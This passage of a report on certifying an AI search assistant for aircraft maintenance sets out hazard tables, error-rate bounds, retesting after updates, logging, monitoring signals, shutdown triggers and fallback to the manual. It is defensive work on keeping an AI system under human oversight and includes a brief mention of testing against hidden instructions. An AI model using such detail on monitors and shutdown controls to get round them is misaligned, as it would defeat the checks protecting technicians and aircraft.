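The FAA and NASA are studying a framework that divides such an argument into three properties. Intent means the specified behaviour is right, correctness means the system carries it out, and innocuity means nothing else the system does has an unacceptable effect. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A model that can write any sentence can do harm in too many ways to list. If the model is only supposed to output a list of page positions, a program can reject anything that isn't a valid list.

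Suppose the assistant covers hydraulic tasks on one aircraft type. A technician enters a question, the model ranks approved tasks, and the task the technician chooses opens in the certified viewer. The claim is that licensed technicians can use the assistant to find current, applicable instructions without increasing the rate of maintenance errors by more than a stated limit. The operator sets that limit before looking at the results.

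| Hazard | Limit in the system | Test evidence | Human check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is for another aircraft | The program takes the serial number from the work order and filters before searching | Comparison of every listed task with the aircraft's records | Read the applicability line | The records themselves are wrong |
| The task is superseded | The page opens from the certified viewer, and a revision mismatch blocks it | Comparison of the index with the manufacturer's current list | Check the revision in the viewer | The current list is late or wrong |
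| The task is similar but wrong | The assistant shows a list and never opens a task on its own | Technicians' own questions, including near-identical tasks | Compare the title and steps with the job | A hurried technician picks the wrong one |
| A directive changes the task | The program displays linked directives beside it | Audit of every link | Planning staff check directives separately | Both checks use the same faulty source |
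| The search finds nothing useful | A fixed message sends the technician to the manual | Questions with no answer in the store | Search the manual directly | Delay, or a guess under time pressure |

The checks in the last two columns count only if they do not depend on the assistant. If an inspector uses the same search to review the finished work, the assistant may lead the inspector to the same wrong page as the person who did the work. The inspector should find the instruction through the ordinary manual.

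Suppose the operator supervises 600 real searches and nobody works from a wrong page. If the searches are independent, the bound for a test with no errors still allows a true error rate of up to 0.5%, or one wrong page a day at 200 searches a day. An inspector who catches nine in ten of the resulting errors would reduce this worst case to one undetected error every ten days.

That is far too weak for work where a single undetected error could endanger an aircraft. The first approval should therefore exclude such work and cover only tasks where someone already inspects the result independently. After 30,000 supervised searches with no wrong page, which would take about five months at the same pace, the bound would fall to one wrong page every 50 days before inspection. The operator could then consider adding more tasks.

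A named manager should accept the remaining risk in a written statement that includes the uncertainty. The manager needs to read both that testing found no errors in 600 searches and that this result is consistent with up to one wrong page a day.

### What to retest after a change

The FAA expects each new version of a learned system to go through safety assurance again. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA's guidance also requires an impact analysis if the hardware or software that runs the model changes. Moving the assistant from a server to a small computer in the hangar would therefore require this analysis, even if the model's name stays the same.

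| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Language model or prompt | New ranking errors, omissions or failures to abstain | The full test with fresh questions, including changed values and hidden instructions |
| Embedding model | Different search results for every question | Rebuild the whole index, then test retrieval and abstention in full |
| Reranker, passage splitting or number of results | Lost conditions, or the right task pushed off the list | Retrieval of complete tasks, then the final output |
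| Manual revision | Old text remains, or new tasks have the wrong applicability | Every changed task, plus a fixed set of questions about unchanged ones |
| Hardware or hosting | Slower or different output | The same questions on both installations, with response times |
| New aircraft type or group of users | Unfamiliar terms, configurations and habits | New questions, a new hazard review and a short user trial |

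Manuals are revised too often for a complete test each time, so a program should compare the old and new editions and list every changed task. For each one, the tester confirms that the search returns the new version and not the old one, and that the filter still selects the right aircraft. For a deleted task, the correct result may be that the search finds nothing.

Unchanged tasks also need some testing. BM25 gives common words less weight, so if a revision adds 50 tasks about hydraulic pumps, the word "hydraulic" counts for less throughout the index, and the order of old results can change. Rerunning a fixed set of questions will reveal these changes, but estimating the error rate requires new questions.

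An operator that uses a model over the internet needs a contract that keeps the model version fixed. The supplier should announce changes in advance and keep the old version available until the operator has tested the new one. If the supplier can replace the model without notice, the operator cannot tell whether it is still using the system it approved.

A search that moves a task higher each time technicians click on it is learning in service, which is easy to overlook. If many technicians clicked on the wrong task, it would move up the results and become easier to choose by mistake. Developers can collect clicks and corrections, but should use them only to prepare a new version for testing. If that version fails, they can restore the previous model and settings while keeping the current manuals.

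### Monitoring, withdrawal and falling back to the manual

The log described earlier lets investigators reconstruct an answer and trace a forged document. To monitor safety, it should also contain the aircraft configuration that the filter used, the full list of tasks on the screen, the task the technician chose, any manual search that followed and the work-order number. The work-order number links the search to the finished job, so investigators can trace an inspector's finding back to the search that caused it.

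Technicians should know who can see these logs. The European Cockpit Association opposes using pilots' data to punish them, and the same concern applies to technicians. If managers use the logs to rank technicians by speed, people may open pages without reading them or stop reporting mistakes.

Engineers should review a random sample of searches every week, but a small sample can miss a problem for weeks. If 1% of searches end at the wrong page, a weekly review of 50 has a 39% chance of including one. Over four weeks, the chance rises to 87%. Software should therefore check the revision and applicability of every page that opens, so that engineers only have to judge whether the page covers the right task.

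Changes in behaviour can give an earlier warning. If technicians suddenly reword their questions more often or return to manual search, an update may have made the assistant worse. A fall in refusals may mean either that the assistant has improved or that it has started to offer tasks when it should abstain.

The operator should decide in advance which signals require action.

| Signal | Action |
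|---|---|
| A superseded or inapplicable page opens as current | Stop the assistant for that manual and trace every recent use |
| The model, index or settings do not match the approved version | Stop the whole assistant |
| An assistant error reaches an aircraft released to service | Stop the affected use, inspect the aircraft and follow the normal reporting rules |
| The program cannot record searches | Stop until logging works again |
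| Refusals, manual searches or response times leave their normal range | Investigate within a fixed time, and stop if the cause remains unknown |

The duty maintenance manager should be able to switch the assistant off without asking the developer or the supplier. Someone outside the project team should help decide when to switch it back on. MeriTalk reports that in November 2026, 24 members of Congress asked the FAA what data and safety reviews had justified expanding SMART and how the agency measured the tool's reliability. An operator should have answers to similar questions about its own system on file before expanding or restarting it.

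When the assistant stops, the screen should show the reason and open the ordinary manual viewer. That viewer needs its own connection to current approved data, or the same fault could disable both. A technician in the middle of a job should find the task again in the viewer before continuing. For work already finished, staff can use the log to identify the aircraft that need a check.

Technicians also need to stay good at searching the manual themselves. The operator can schedule some tasks each month without the assistant and occasionally shut it down without notice, though not during urgent work. New technicians should learn how the manual is organized before they use the assistant.

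During a shutdown, 200 manual searches would take about 20 working hours longer each day, going by the search times from Jo's trial. If the maintenance schedule leaves no room for those hours, a manager will be under pressure to keep a suspect assistant running, so the operator should plan for extra staff or later departures before the assistant enters service.
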